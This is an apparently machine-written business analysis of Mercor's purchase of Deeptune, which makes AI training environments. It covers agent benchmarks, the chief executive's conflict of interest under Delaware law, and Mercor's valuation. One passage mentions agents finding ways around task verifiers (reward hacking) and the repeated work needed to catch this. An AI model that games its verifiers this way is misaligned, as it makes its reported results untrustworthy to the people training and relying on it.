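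Andreessen Horowitz, which had just invested in Deeptune, said that labs' models had improved on tests of computer use after training in the company's environments. Labs train on material from many suppliers, so Deeptune's environments may not explain the improvement.

### Could Mercor have stayed a customer?

Mercor was already buying from Deeptune. Barber and Denain report that simple website copies cost around $20,000 each, and one of their interviewees put the price of a detailed copy of a complex product like Slack at about $300,000. If Mercor had bought 50 detailed copies a year at that price, it would have spent $15 million, about 2% of the $660 million a year it was keeping at June's pace.

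But Deeptune could have sold the same copies to Mercor's rivals. Two founders of environment companies said exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones. On that basis, exclusive rights to 50 detailed copies could have cost Mercor $60 million to $75 million a year. Deeptune also sold directly to labs, so it might have hired its own experts and competed with Mercor.

A rival seller of expert data, such as Handshake or Surge AI, might also have bought Deeptune. Mercor would then have had to find a new supplier or let a competitor see what it was ordering. Meta's investment in Scale AI had put labs in the same position, and Mercor had gained customers as a result, so its founders knew the danger.

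Owning Deeptune should also help Mercor fix faulty environments faster. If agents find a way around a verifier, an expert may need to rewrite the task while an engineer changes the software, and they can do this more easily if they work for the same company. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

### Could Mercor have built the software itself?

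Mercor had already built some environments. For its agent benchmark, professionals spent five to ten days creating each of 33 simulated projects, with files and background material, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. Mercor also wrote Archipelago, the software that runs agents on those projects and evaluates them.

Mercor had already bought another environment builder, Sepal AI. Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor, wrote in *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (6 February 2026) that Sepal produced training data, evaluations and reinforcement learning environments. Engineers and operators from Vercel and Turing founded Sepal in 2024, according to the startup investor Y Combinator. Mercor therefore had people who could build environments five months before it announced the Deeptune deal.

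Building copies of Deeptune's software would probably have cost less than buying the company. At the prices above, 200 applications would cost between $4 million and $60 million, including the seller's profit. Deeptune's sale price is unknown, but Series A investors often buy about a fifth of a company, a share that would have valued Deeptune at around $215 million in March. If Mercor paid anything like that, most of the money went toward the team, its relationships with labs and the time saved.

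Mercor had reason to move quickly in July 2026. Lazarus reports that its billings had roughly doubled that spring and that labs wanted full replicas of business software. Foody told her that Mercor already led the market in environments. If so, buying Deeptune was a way to keep that lead, though his announcement called Deeptune's software "the missing piece". Mercor's experts gave it plenty of tasks to sell, but it may have had trouble producing realistic software fast enough.

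Labs can still build their own environments after the purchase. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently been doing "substantially more" of this, partly to avoid paying suppliers' margins and to keep their training plans secret. Software companies can build them too. According to *Salesforce Koa* (2026), Salesforce trained its own model partly in a simulated set of business tools, where the model scored only if the final records matched the correct ones.

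### When did the deal close?

Reports differ on whether Mercor already owned Deeptune on 9 July. Foody announced that day that Mercor "will acquire" the company. Lazarus wrote that the acquisition had closed, as did Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. The Next Web used both "is buying" and "has bought" in one article. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Deeptune, gives no closing date.

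Companies often announce a purchase after signing the contract but before the deal closes, which would explain Foody's wording. By 10 November he had written that Mercor "acquired" Deeptune earlier in the year, so the deal had closed by then, possibly on the day of the announcement.

### How well do agents do office work now?

Mercor tests agents with benchmarks called APEX, the AI Productivity Index. APEX-Agents, the one with the 33 simulated projects, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. When Mercor launched APEX-Agents early in 2026, the best model scored 24%. By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

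Part of that rise comes from changes to the test. In September Mercor cut it to 80 tasks per field and added information that some of the original tasks lacked, which raised scores overall. But the top score on the new version was 68.6% at its release, so the leading models improved by nearly 16 points in less than three months.

Agents do much worse on some other kinds of work. These are the top scores on five of the benchmarks Mercor publishes:

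| Benchmark | Work tested | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting with spreadsheets and other software | Gemini 4 Argon | 71.5% |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support at a financial company | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.8% |
| OpenWorldEngineer | Long engineering and research problems | Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% |
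| Harvey LAB | Finished legal documents | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.4% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring, so the last row doesn't mean that agents fail at three-quarters of legal work. Agents do much better on the legal tasks in APEX-Agents.

Consistency is another problem. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable of the top models on APEX-Agents in September, but Bennett and colleagues found that it completed only 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts. An employer who has to check every result may save little time, even if most are right. Newer models score higher on single attempts and are probably more consistent too.

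Most jobs have hardly any tests like these. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that existing benchmarks barely cover. Some of those hours go to physical work that no office simulation could test, and the estimate leaves out benchmarks that models have already mastered. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells such tests. Still, a model's high score in banking and law is weak evidence that it can do other jobs, such as a court clerk's.

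### Will environments replace the experts?

Deeptune's lead investor thought environments would reduce the need for human labor. Mascorro and Casado (2026) wrote in *Investing in Deeptune* that environments turn data "from a labor problem into an engineering and research problem". If they are right, labs will have less reason to pay Mercor for experts' time.

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and several universities, provide the best evidence for this view. They had AI agents build 94 imitation web applications and produce 32,112 tasks with verifiers. For each task, one agent prepared the starting records and the correct result. Another agent wrote the verifier without seeing the first agent's scripts, so that the verifier would check the result and not the method. Training on about a third of the tasks raised the larger of two open models from 62.2% to 72.6% on a standard test of computer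 use, but by only two points on a separate test of web browsing.

That experiment also points to a risk for Deeptune, whose collection will become less valuable if agents can build software copies by themselves. But the researchers found that going from 10 environments to 80 improved the results in ways that more practice in the same few did not. A large collection is therefore useful to a lab, even if it gets cheaper to make.

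Surge AI reached a more encouraging conclusion for experts in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which describes its simulation of a customer support organization. A model trained in the simulation passed 36.76% of tasks that weren't in its training, up from 25.37%, and also improved on three outside tests. Surge gives expert-written rubrics as one of three likely reasons. But Surge sells expert work, as Mercor does, and the result doesn't show how the model would have done with AI-written rubrics.

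Whether an environment needs experts depends largely on the task. Software can check whether an amount changed from $84,000 to $48,000, and an AI model can probably write thousands of tasks like that. To judge a memo on whether a contract is enforceable, the verifier needs a rubric that reflects legal knowledge. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more than machine learning knowledge when writing tasks.

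Prices suggest that tasks can cost a lab as much as the software. Barber and Denain found that most cost between $200 and $2,000 each, so 500 tasks for a $300,000 copy of Slack would add $100,000 to $1 million. Labs also have a reason to pay for good tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a lab spends $480 on computing each time it trains on a task, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at $15 per million. Using the task five times costs $2,400, so a lab that saves a few hundred dollars by buying a faulty task may waste much more on computing. Mechanize sells environments itself, and computing prices change quickly, but the argument holds as long as computing costs more than the task.

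Tasks also stop being useful sooner than the software they run in. The best models now score above 80% on APEX-Agents, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would stop using a task for training before scores got that high. A lab can keep the copied applications but has to buy harder tasks to run in them. So for now, more environments will probably bring Mercor's experts more work, even as AI writes a growing share of the simple tasks.

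Buying Deeptune makes sense for Mercor whether labs need more experts or fewer. It gives Mercor software for experts' tasks to run in if demand for experts grows, and a product that requires fewer hours of expert work if demand falls, though in that case Mercor will face competition from anyone who can get AI agents to build copies cheaply.

### Deeptune inside Mercor

Deeptune's team joined Mercor in New York. In July, Foody presented the deal as useful to both labs and ordinary businesses, but his November announcement put businesses first. He said Mercor bought Deeptune because the tests Mercor builds for companies show where an agent needs more training, and Deeptune's environments give the agent somewhere to practice. He also said that part of the $750 million Mercor had just raised would go toward building more environments.

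The change fits Mercor's plan to depend less on the labs that supply 91% of its revenue. But a bank has its own approval rules, customer categories and old software, and Mercor may have to recreate some of these for each client, as well as providing a standard copy of Salesforce. That would take more engineering time per sale than offering the same copy to several labs, and would make it harder to earn the software-like margins Mercor has forecast. Foody did not say how many environments Mercor had sold since July or how much they had brought in.

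## Did the chief executive's stake in Deeptune create a conflict of interest?

Foody had a conflict of interest because he ran the company that bought Deeptune while he personally owned part of Deeptune. He probably stood to lose far more than he gained if Mercor overpaid, so he had little reason to push the price up. But Mercor has not said whether anyone without a stake reviewed the deal. Foody's interest in a low price could also have been a problem for Deeptune's other shareholders.

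### From investor to buyer in 16 weeks

Foody met Deeptune's chief executive, Tim Lupo, around mid-2024. In the July 2026 announcement, Foody wrote that he invested because he was impressed by Lupo's technical ambition and early belief that a shortage of environments would hold AI back.

Foody's stake in Deeptune became public on 19 March 2026, when Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*, named him as one of the round's angel investors, individuals who invested their own money. Mercor announced the purchase 16 weeks later. That morning, Foody told Lazarus that he was already thinking of buying Deeptune when he invested, and that a purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation".

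Both explanations can be true, since people often want to buy companies they admire. The second matters more here because it means Foody invested his own money in a company he already thought Mercor might buy.

He also calls himself "an early investor", although his only known investment in Deeptune was in the March round. If he had also bought shares earlier, presumably at a lower price, his stake and profit could both be larger than those from the March round alone.

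### What is still private

Several facts that would help to judge the deal are not public:

- how much Foody invested, and what share of Deeptune he owned
- what Mercor paid, and whether it paid in cash, in its own shares or in both
- when the two companies began to discuss a sale, and whether Foody invested before or after that
- what Foody told Mercor's directors about his stake, and whether directors with no interest in Deeptune approved the purchase
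- whether Foody kept his profit.

The Next Web pointed out in July that public reporting had not established whether Mercor's board or outside investors reviewed the chief executive's stake in Deeptune. They may well have reviewed it without this becoming public, because private companies rarely publish board votes.

### When a chief executive is on both sides

Mercor is probably a Delaware corporation, as most American startups with venture capital are, but there is little public evidence of this. Mercor chose Delaware law for its *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions*, though a company from any state can do the same. If Mercor is a Delaware corporation, Delaware law governs the duties of its directors and officers, even though the company operates from San Francisco.

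Those duties include loyalty, so Foody has to put Mercor's interests ahead of his own when he acts for it. He may still have a personal interest in a deal that Mercor makes. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which the state rewrote in March 2025, covers such deals. According to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025), the old version provided only that a conflict did not by itself make a contract void. It did not address whether the director or officer had breached a duty.

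The new version protects directors and officers from more. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), a court cannot award damages against them because of the conflict, or order a remedy such as undoing the deal, if the deal passes any one of these tests:

1. **Approval by directors.** A majority of the disinterested directors vote for the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. They must know the important facts, including what part the interested person played in starting and negotiating it.
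2. **Approval by shareholders.** The disinterested shareholders get the same facts, and a majority of the votes they cast, without coercion, are in favor.
3. **Fairness.** The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders. Delaware courts have traditionally looked at both the price and the way the two sides reached it.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld these protections on 27 February 2026 in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains, so they were in force when Mercor bought Deeptune. They may not be the only defense. H2O's *DGCL § 144* (2026), part of a law school casebook, notes that the section is not worded as the only way to clear a conflicted deal. Foody could also argue that his stake was too small to affect his judgment.

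The first test depends on who counts as disinterested. Mercor's full board is not public, though a copy of Wikipedia's article on Mercor lists co-founder Surya Midha as chairman. Suppose, for illustration, that the board consists of the three founders and two outside investors. If only Foody has a conflict, three of the other four directors must vote yes. But under the law, a director also isn't disinterested if they have a relationship with the interested person close enough to impair their judgment. Midha and Hiremath have known Foody since high school and built the company with him. If a court decided that they were too close to him, most of the board would have a conflict, and the approval would have to come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors, so both outside investors would have to agree.

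The law presumes that directors of a listed company are disinterested if they meet the stock exchange's standards for independence, and a judge read that presumption broadly in June 2026 in Ayers v. Foley, according to *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026). Mercor is private, so its directors do not get this presumption.

Stricter rules apply to a controlling shareholder. Forbes estimates that each founder owns 21% of Mercor, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). A shareholder without a majority counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and power over how the company is run. Foody's 21% falls short unless his shares carry extra votes, as founders' shares sometimes do. The three founders together own about 63%, but the law would treat them as a controlling group only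 if they had an agreement or understanding to act together. In that case, a committee approving the deal would also need the power to negotiate and reject it.

Mercor's shareholders could find out what happened by using the same 2025 act, which lets them inspect board minutes and the materials directors received if they have a proper purpose and ask for records specifically related to it. The company can require them to keep what they learn confidential, so an investor could get a full answer that the public never hears.

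### Was the investment Mercor's to make?

Approval of the July purchase would not settle whether Foody should have invested in March. Mercor was not a party to that investment, so the question falls under a different rule, the corporate opportunity doctrine. It bars directors and officers from taking for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to their company.

The classic Delaware case is Guth v. Loft, from 1939. Charles Guth was president of Loft, a company that made candy and ran soda fountains, when he acquired a large interest in Pepsi-Cola for himself. He used Loft's money, staff and facilities to build the business. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft.

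In Broz v. Cellular Information Systems (1996), the same court said judges should consider whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or reasonable expectation in it, and whether taking it put the executive at odds with his duties. No single factor decides the case.

Mercor could afford an angel investment, having raised $350 million the previous October. The investment was also close to Mercor's business. On 6 February, six weeks before Foody's stake in Deeptune became public, Orrick announced Mercor's purchase of Sepal AI, another maker of environments.

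It is less clear that Mercor could have expected a place in the round. Deeptune sold to labs directly and might not have wanted a large data supplier as a shareholder. Lupo may have offered Foody the shares because he knew him, and an offer made to an executive personally is easier to defend than one meant for the company. Nothing suggests that Foody used Mercor's money, whereas Guth had used Loft's.

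Foody's statement to Lazarus makes the last factor harder for him. An executive who buys land because he expects his employer to need it can profit when the employer buys it from him, and the employer might have paid less by buying it first. Foody could answer that he was helping Mercor get closer to Deeptune, but Mercor could have made the investment itself, or he could have offered it the chance. Under Broz, an executive does not have to present an opportunity to the board, but doing so gives him strong protection. It is not public whether Foody presented the Deeptune investment to Mercor's board.

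If Mercor sued and won, Foody would probably have to give up his profit. Suppose he invested $215,000 for 0.1% of Deeptune when it was worth $215 million, and Mercor then paid twice that valuation. His profit would be $215,000, which would hardly be worth the legal fees to recover. The $215 million valuation is a rough estimate from the size of the March round, and the other figures are invented.

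### Would Foody gain if Mercor overpaid?

Suppose Foody owned 21% of Mercor, as Forbes estimates, and 0.1% of Deeptune, a figure made up for this example. If Mercor overpaid for Deeptune by $1 million in cash, he would receive $1,000 of that as a Deeptune shareholder, but his stake in Mercor would lose about $210,000 in value.

The table shows how the result changes with his stake in Deeptune. All the stakes are invented, and the figures ignore taxes and any special rights attached to the shares.

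| Foody's share of Deeptune | Gain from Deeptune | Loss through Mercor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $210,000 | loses $209,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $210,000 | loses $200,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $210,000 | loses $160,000 |
| 25% | $250,000 | $210,000 | gains $40,000 |

Foody would profit from Mercor overpaying for Deeptune only if he owned a larger share of Deeptune than of Mercor. That is very unlikely, because the March investors together probably bought only about a fifth of Deeptune, and Foody was one of several. His loss on Mercor would be on paper and his gain on Deeptune might be in cash, but with a small Deeptune stake, the loss would exceed the gain by too much for that to matter much.

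Paying in Mercor shares would make the price harder to judge. If Mercor gave Deeptune's owners $300 million of its shares at its October 2025 valuation of $10 billion, those shares would be worth roughly $600 million at the $20 billion valuation it was already discussing with investors. Foody would still lose much more through Mercor than he gained through Deeptune. But Mercor's directors would have needed to know about the funding talks to understand how much Mercor was paying.

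The same arithmetic suggests that Foody had no financial reason to make Mercor buy a company it didn't need. If Mercor paid $300 million for a business worth only $200 million to it, his share of the loss would be $21 million, while his 0.1% of Deeptune would bring him $300,000.

His judgment is a more realistic worry. Foody had picked Deeptune in March, with a purchase in mind, and people tend to be less critical of ideas they have already backed. Mercor could probably have built similar software for less than the price of the company, so it needed someone to compare that option with the purchase and to look at other environment makers. A director who had not invested in Deeptune would have been better suited to do this.

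### Deeptune's other shareholders

Foody's incentives look worse from the point of view of Deeptune's other shareholders, because he would gain from a lower sale price. With 21% of Mercor and 0.1% of Deeptune, he would be $209,000 better off for every $1 million that Mercor took off the price.

A small shareholder is generally free to want that. It would be a problem if Foody had used confidential information. Startups often send their investors updates on sales, hiring and cash, and a buyer who knows when a company will run out of money can bargain harder. Lazarus wrote that the investment gave Foody "a front-row seat", but what he saw is unknown. Angel investors with small stakes often receive little information, and Mercor could already judge Deeptune's products as a customer. There is no public evidence that Foody misused anything he learned.

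Andreessen Horowitz was well placed to resist a low price. It led Deeptune's March funding round, so it probably owned far more of the company than Foody did, and lead investors can often block a sale. The new money also put Deeptune under less pressure to accept a poor offer. Employees who held shares would have had less say in the sale.

It is also unclear whether anyone else had a chance to bid. Handshake or Surge AI might have paid more to keep Deeptune away from Mercor. If Deeptune negotiated only with Mercor, its shareholders may have received less than they could have. But approaching rivals would have taken time and might have discouraged Mercor. Deeptune's directors could also reasonably have preferred an offer from a buyer they knew.

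### The case for Foody

Foody was open about the investment. His name was in the March coverage, he mentioned the stake in the announcement of the purchase, and he volunteered a motive that a more cautious executive would have kept private. The publicity would also help him legally, because section 144 counts facts that directors already know as well as facts formally disclosed to them. But the March coverage did not give the size of his stake or say that he hoped Mercor would buy the company, so he would have had to tell the directors those things himself.

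Investing before a purchase can also help the buyer. Large companies often take a small stake in a startup to get to know its team and hear early if it is for sale. If Foody's investment made Lupo more willing to sell to Mercor, Mercor's other shareholders benefited from a risk that Foody took with his own money.

They would have had the same benefit if he had agreed to pass any profit on to Mercor. On the invented figures above, that would have cost him $215,000, when his Mercor shares were worth about $2 billion on paper.

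## How did the $20 billion valuation come about, and what does it assume?

In November 2026 investors put money into Mercor at a $20 billion valuation, which the company had been discussing since July. That was 10 times June's gross revenue run rate and about 30 times the net run rate, the part Mercor keeps. For those investors to earn 20% a year over five years, Mercor would have to be worth about $50 billion by the end of 2031. It could get there if its revenue grew 31% a year, its gross margin reached the level it forecasts for 2027, and buyers then paid 10 times net revenue.

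### From $250 million to $10 billion

Investors valued Mercor at $250 million in September 2024, according to Sacra. In February 2025 it raised $100 million at a $2 billion valuation, and that October it raised $350 million at $10 billion. Felicis led both rounds. The $20 billion valuation in November 2026 was 80 times the September 2024 valuation.

TechCrunch reported that Mercor discussed a valuation of $8 billion in the summer of 2025, and that by September it wanted at least $10 billion and was telling investors it had several offers. In 2026 the valuation stayed at $20 billion for four months, even though revenue was probably still growing quickly.

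### Four months of talks

When Bloomberg reported the new talks on 9 July 2026, Mercor said it had at least one term sheet at about $20 billion. A term sheet usually isn't binding, so the investor could still withdraw after inspecting the company's accounts, contracts and lawsuits. No report named the investor.

Forbes expected a $500 million round to close by the end of July, but no announcement had come by then. In August, The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reported, citing a person with knowledge of the process, that Nvidia had discussed taking part. General Catalyst, an existing Mercor shareholder, was also involved, apparently as the lead investor. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Weighs Investment in Round Valuing Mercor at $20 Billion* (2026) gave the same account of Nvidia's interest on 19 August.

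Mercor announced the $750 million round on 10 November. Foody listed 13 investors, including Nvidia, Salesforce, Zoom and funds managed by affiliates of Apollo, though the list may not be complete. General Catalyst was on it, but Riley noted that Mercor named no lead investor.

A lead investor normally negotiates the price and invests the most, but outsiders can't tell who set this one. This matters because existing shareholders gain on paper from a high price. Riley identifies three of the 13 investors, Benchmark, Felicis and General Catalyst, as returning. The other ten had less reason to want a high price, which makes the valuation more credible, though how much each invested is not public.

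The reasons for the delay are not public either. Investors may have wanted someone to test Mercor's findings on the data breach, or wanted to see more months of revenue after the spring jump. The round also grew, and Mercor either added a sale of employee shares or had planned one all along. US rules require such an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, which could explain about a month of the wait.

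### What the $750 million bought

According to 茄子, the July reports described the $20 billion as a post-money valuation, which includes the cash the company has just raised. If the same was true in November, the investors got 3.75% of Mercor for their $750 million (750 ÷ 20,000). An even split among 13 investors would be about $58 million each, for less than 0.3% of the company.

Some of the $750 million went to employees rather than to Mercor, because the round included a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders. Mercor did not disclose how much employees received or who sold, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026). The round may have grown because employees sold $250 million of shares on top of the $500 million Mercor was reportedly seeking in July, but this is a guess.

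A tender lets employees sell some of their shares without waiting for Mercor to be sold or go public. It can help a company keep its staff, and employees' decision to sell doesn't by itself suggest that they have lost confidence. But Mercor has less new money to spend than the headline suggests.

The $20 billion figure is also calculated as if all of Mercor's shares were equally valuable. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back first if the company is sold. If the whole $750 million bought shares with that right and Mercor was later sold for $5 billion, the investors could take back their $750 million. Without that right, their 3.75% stake would bring them only about $188 million. An investor with this protection can therefore accept a higher valuation than a buyer of ordinary shares should. The terms of Mercor's round are private,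 and any shares bought from employees may not carry the same rights.

### Is that 10 times revenue or 71 times?

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its revenue. Mercor's depends heavily on which revenue goes into the calculation.

| Revenue used | Amount | $20 billion divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross run rate in June 2026 | $2 billion | 10 |
| Net run rate in June 2026 | $600 million to $800 million | 25 to 33 |
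| Gross revenue, July 2025 to June 2026 | about $920 million | about 22 |
| Net revenue, July 2025 to June 2026 | about $280 million | about 71 |

The Next Web calculated the range of 25 to 33 in July and called it "aggressive, though not unheard of" for a company growing so fast. The multiple of 22 relies on an estimate of revenue in early 2025, but it can't be far off. Mercor's revenue for the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026 was about $975 million, so the multiple for the last twelve of those months must be above 20.

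Last year's revenue is a poor guide to next year's for a fast-growing company, so the run rate is the more useful starting point, although Mercor's is based on a single month. Net revenue is the better measure of what the shares are worth, because shareholders can't receive the money paid to the experts.

By November, the $20 billion valuation looked lower relative to Mercor's revenue. Sacra estimated a run rate of $3 billion at the end of October, which would make the valuation about 7 times gross revenue and 20 times net. If Sacra is right, Mercor billed about $1.6 billion over the twelve months to October, which gives a multiple of 12 or 13.

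### Why the multiple fell while the price doubled

In October 2025, Mercor told investors it was on track for $500 million of annualized revenue, according to Data Phoenix's *Mercor raises $350M at $10B valuation*. The $10 billion valuation was 20 times that figure. By July 2026, the run rate had quadrupled to $2 billion and the valuation had doubled to $20 billion, so the multiple had fallen to 10.

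| Date | Valuation | Gross run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $2 billion | $75 million | 27 |
| October 2025 | $10 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| July 2026 (talks) | $20 billion | $2 billion | 10 |
| November 2026 | $20 billion | $3 billion (Sacra's estimate) | 7 |

The fall in the multiple may be smaller than it looks, because the $500 million run rate was probably out of date when the round closed. Judging by what Mercor was paying its experts, the run rate was probably already $780 million to $910 million, which would make the multiple 11 to 13.

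Investors had good reason to pay a lower multiple in 2026, because a high multiple is largely a payment for future growth. The October 2025 investors paid only 5 times the run rate that Mercor reached eight months later. In mid-2026, Mercor forecast a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year. If that forecast was right, the 2026 investors were paying about 7 times the run rate of six months later, so by this measure the 2026 price was more expensive.

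Risk may also have lowered the multiple, since Mercor had a data breach and lost Meta as a customer between the two rounds. But it was keeping 33% of its billings, up from 27%, which made each dollar of gross revenue more valuable.

### What would give investors 20% a year?

Investors make money if someone later pays more for their shares, through a sale of the company or a stock market listing. The calculation below is a simple model of what that would take. All of its inputs are assumptions:

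- Investors buy at $20 billion and sell five years later, at the end of 2031.
- They want 20% a year, which multiplies their money by 2.49, so Mercor must be worth $49.8 billion.
- Mercor is billing $2.8 billion a year at the end of 2026, as it forecast.
- It pays no dividends and issues no new shares.
- A buyer in 2031 pays a multiple of net revenue, called the exit multiple.

The value in 2031 is then:

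value = annual billings × gross margin × exit multiple

With a 46% margin and an exit multiple of 10, Mercor would need billings of $10.8 billion a year (49.8 ÷ 0.46 ÷ 10). That is 3.9 times the starting $2.8 billion, or growth of 31% a year. The table gives the growth needed for other combinations of margin and multiple.

| Gross margin in 2031 | Exit multiple of 5 | Exit multiple of 10 | Exit multiple of 15 |
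|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (as in the second quarter of 2026) | 61% a year | 40% a year | 29% a year |
| 46% (Mercor's forecast for 2027) | 51% a year | 31% a year | 21% a year |
| 56% (Mercor's forecast for 2030) | 45% a year | 26% a year | 16% a year |

Starting from Sacra's $3 billion instead of $2.8 billion would lower each figure by only about two percentage points.

The exit multiple makes the largest difference, and Mercor has the least control over it. If a buyer in 2031 still paid 30 times net revenue, Mercor could stay at a 33% margin, grow by only 12% a year and still give investors their 20%. That is unlikely, because buyers pay 30 times net revenue for very fast growth. Even a multiple of 10 is generous for a mature company. If Mercor turned a quarter of its net revenue into profit, the buyer would be paying 40 times annual profit at that multiple, and 20 times at a multiple of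 5.

The same model can also be run forward, to find the return that follows from a given path.

| Growth in billings | Gross margin | Exit multiple | Value in 2031 | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 10 | $84 billion | 33% |
| 25% | 46% | 10 | $39 billion | 14% |
| 25% | 33% | 10 | $28 billion | 7% |
| 15% | 33% | 5 | $9 billion | −14% |

In the third row, Mercor triples its billings and investors earn just 7% a year for holding shares in a risky private company. Meeting the margin forecast for 2027 would double that return. In the last row, billings double but investors lose more than half their money, unless their shares carry the right to be repaid first.

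These returns are slightly too high, because growing companies nearly always issue more shares to pay staff or raise money. If new shares reduced the investors' stake in Mercor by a tenth over the five years, each return would fall by about two percentage points a year.

Growth of 31% a year is far slower than the tenfold growth Mercor achieved in one year, but at $10.8 billion, Mercor alone would bill about as much as insiders thought the whole market for this material was worth in 2025. If Mercor also met its forecast that foundation model companies would supply less than a third of revenue, other customers would have to pay it at least $7.2 billion a year. That is 40 times the roughly $180 million a year they were paying at June's pace, while the labs' spending would only have to double.

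So the investors are mostly betting on customers that Mercor barely has yet, though the labs could instead buy far more than Mercor forecasts.

### What are Mercor's rivals worth?

Mercor's valuation looks ordinary compared with those of some rivals and very high compared with Handshake's. But most of the rivals' valuations are old, and some are prices that investors never paid.

| Company | Valuation | How the figure arose | Revenue | Multiple |
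|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $20 billion | Funding round, November 2026 | $2 billion gross run rate, June 2026 | 10 |
| Scale AI | about $29 billion | Meta's investment, June 2025 | $870 million in 2024 | 33 |
| Surge AI | $25 billion or more | Talks, July 2025 | $1.4 billion in 2025 | 18 |
| Handshake | $3.5 billion | Funding round, January 2022 | $1.1 billion gross run rate, April 2026 | 3 |
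| Handshake | $2.5 billion | Estimate from share trading, May 2026 | $1.1 billion gross run rate, April 2026 | 2 |

Meta's investment in Scale is a poor guide to what a data supplier is worth. Meta paid partly to hire Scale's chief executive and his colleagues. Scale then lost customers, and no later investment has shown what the company is worth without them.

In July 2025, Surge sought up to $1 billion in its first outside funding, part of it through the sale of existing shares, according to Sacra's *Surge AI*. Reuters first reported a valuation above $15 billion, and later that month Bloomberg reported at least $25 billion. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives a projected valuation as high as $30 billion and 2025 revenue of $1.4 billion. None of these accounts reports that the round closed, so the valuation remains an asking price. A valuation of $25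 billion would be about 18 times Surge's 2025 revenue. Mercor's $20 billion valuation is 10 to 11 times the $1.8 billion to $2 billion it was likely to bill in 2026.

Handshake is the closest match. Its last funding round was in January 2022, when it was still a career network for students. TrueUp, a tech jobs site, cites a newer valuation estimate of $2.5 billion from Caplight, which tracks trading in private companies' shares. Sacra estimates that in April 2026 Handshake was billing $1.1 billion a year and keeping about $450 million of it, though Huxiu puts the amount kept at about $300 million. At Mercor's multiple of 10 times billings, Handshake would be worth $11 billion.

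Perhaps Handshake is badly undervalued. Trades in private shares are rare, sellers often accept a discount, and the estimate may not yet reflect the growth of a business that was tiny a year earlier. A new funding round could quickly close much of the gap. But if buyers who knew about Handshake's revenue did refuse to value the company at more than $2.5 billion, that would suggest Mercor's price is too high.

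Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* puts data suppliers' gross margins across the industry at 30 to 40% and their valuations at about 30 times annualized net revenue. Mercor's price in July was almost exactly that multiple. Handshake's recorded prices are at far lower multiples, so the rule evidently doesn't hold for every supplier. An industry multiple also can't show whether the whole industry is overpriced.

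The most recent comparison is Snorkel AI, a smaller supplier, which raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Investors were therefore still putting large sums into training data companies other than Mercor that autumn.

### The investors' case

Jai Das, president of Sapphire Ventures, a venture capital firm that joined the November round, explained the investors' argument to Riley. Labs have been the main buyers of expert data so far, but Das expects that to change as open models become good enough for ordinary companies to build on. He said Mercor's years with the labs had produced "something hard to replicate".

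There is already some sign of the change. Non-lab customers developing their own models drove part of Mercor's growth in the spring, according to Outlook Business. That part can't have been large, since such customers supplied about 9% of revenue in the first half of the year.

The evidence on demand is stronger. Outlook Business also reported in July that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, or nearly $1.5 billion a year. If contractors were getting two-thirds of what customers paid, customers were paying about $2.2 billion a year, so Foody's $2 billion figure probably wasn't based on one unusually busy week. The same article says Mercor has been profitable since its launch. Many AI companies at this valuation lose money, and a profitable one is less likely to need more from its investors.

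Sacra adds another reason why the business might last. Banks, consultancies and law firms are unlikely to share their working methods with AI labs, which could use them to automate the firms' services. The labs can instead learn from the firms' former employees, and they will need a company like Mercor to find these people for as long as the firms guard their methods.

That argument is in tension with the plan to sell to the same firms. Foody wrote in his November announcement that the clearest picture of valuable work "lives inside enterprises" and that what Mercor learns on one side makes it better on the other. He may have meant general experience in building tests, not client data. But a bank that worries about being automated will want a contract that states exactly what Mercor can reuse.

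### The skeptics' case

Sacra's article on Handshake says that the labs' suppliers sell a commodity, that little stops customers from switching, and that eight labs and large cloud companies account for most of the spending. This is hard to reconcile with Das's view that Mercor has built something difficult to copy. Handshake's rise from almost nothing to about $1 billion in a year supports the skeptics, at least on whether a rival can find enough experts. Mercor may still be better at checking the work, which could justify a higher price, but an eightfold gap between two similar companies seems too large to explain by quality alone.

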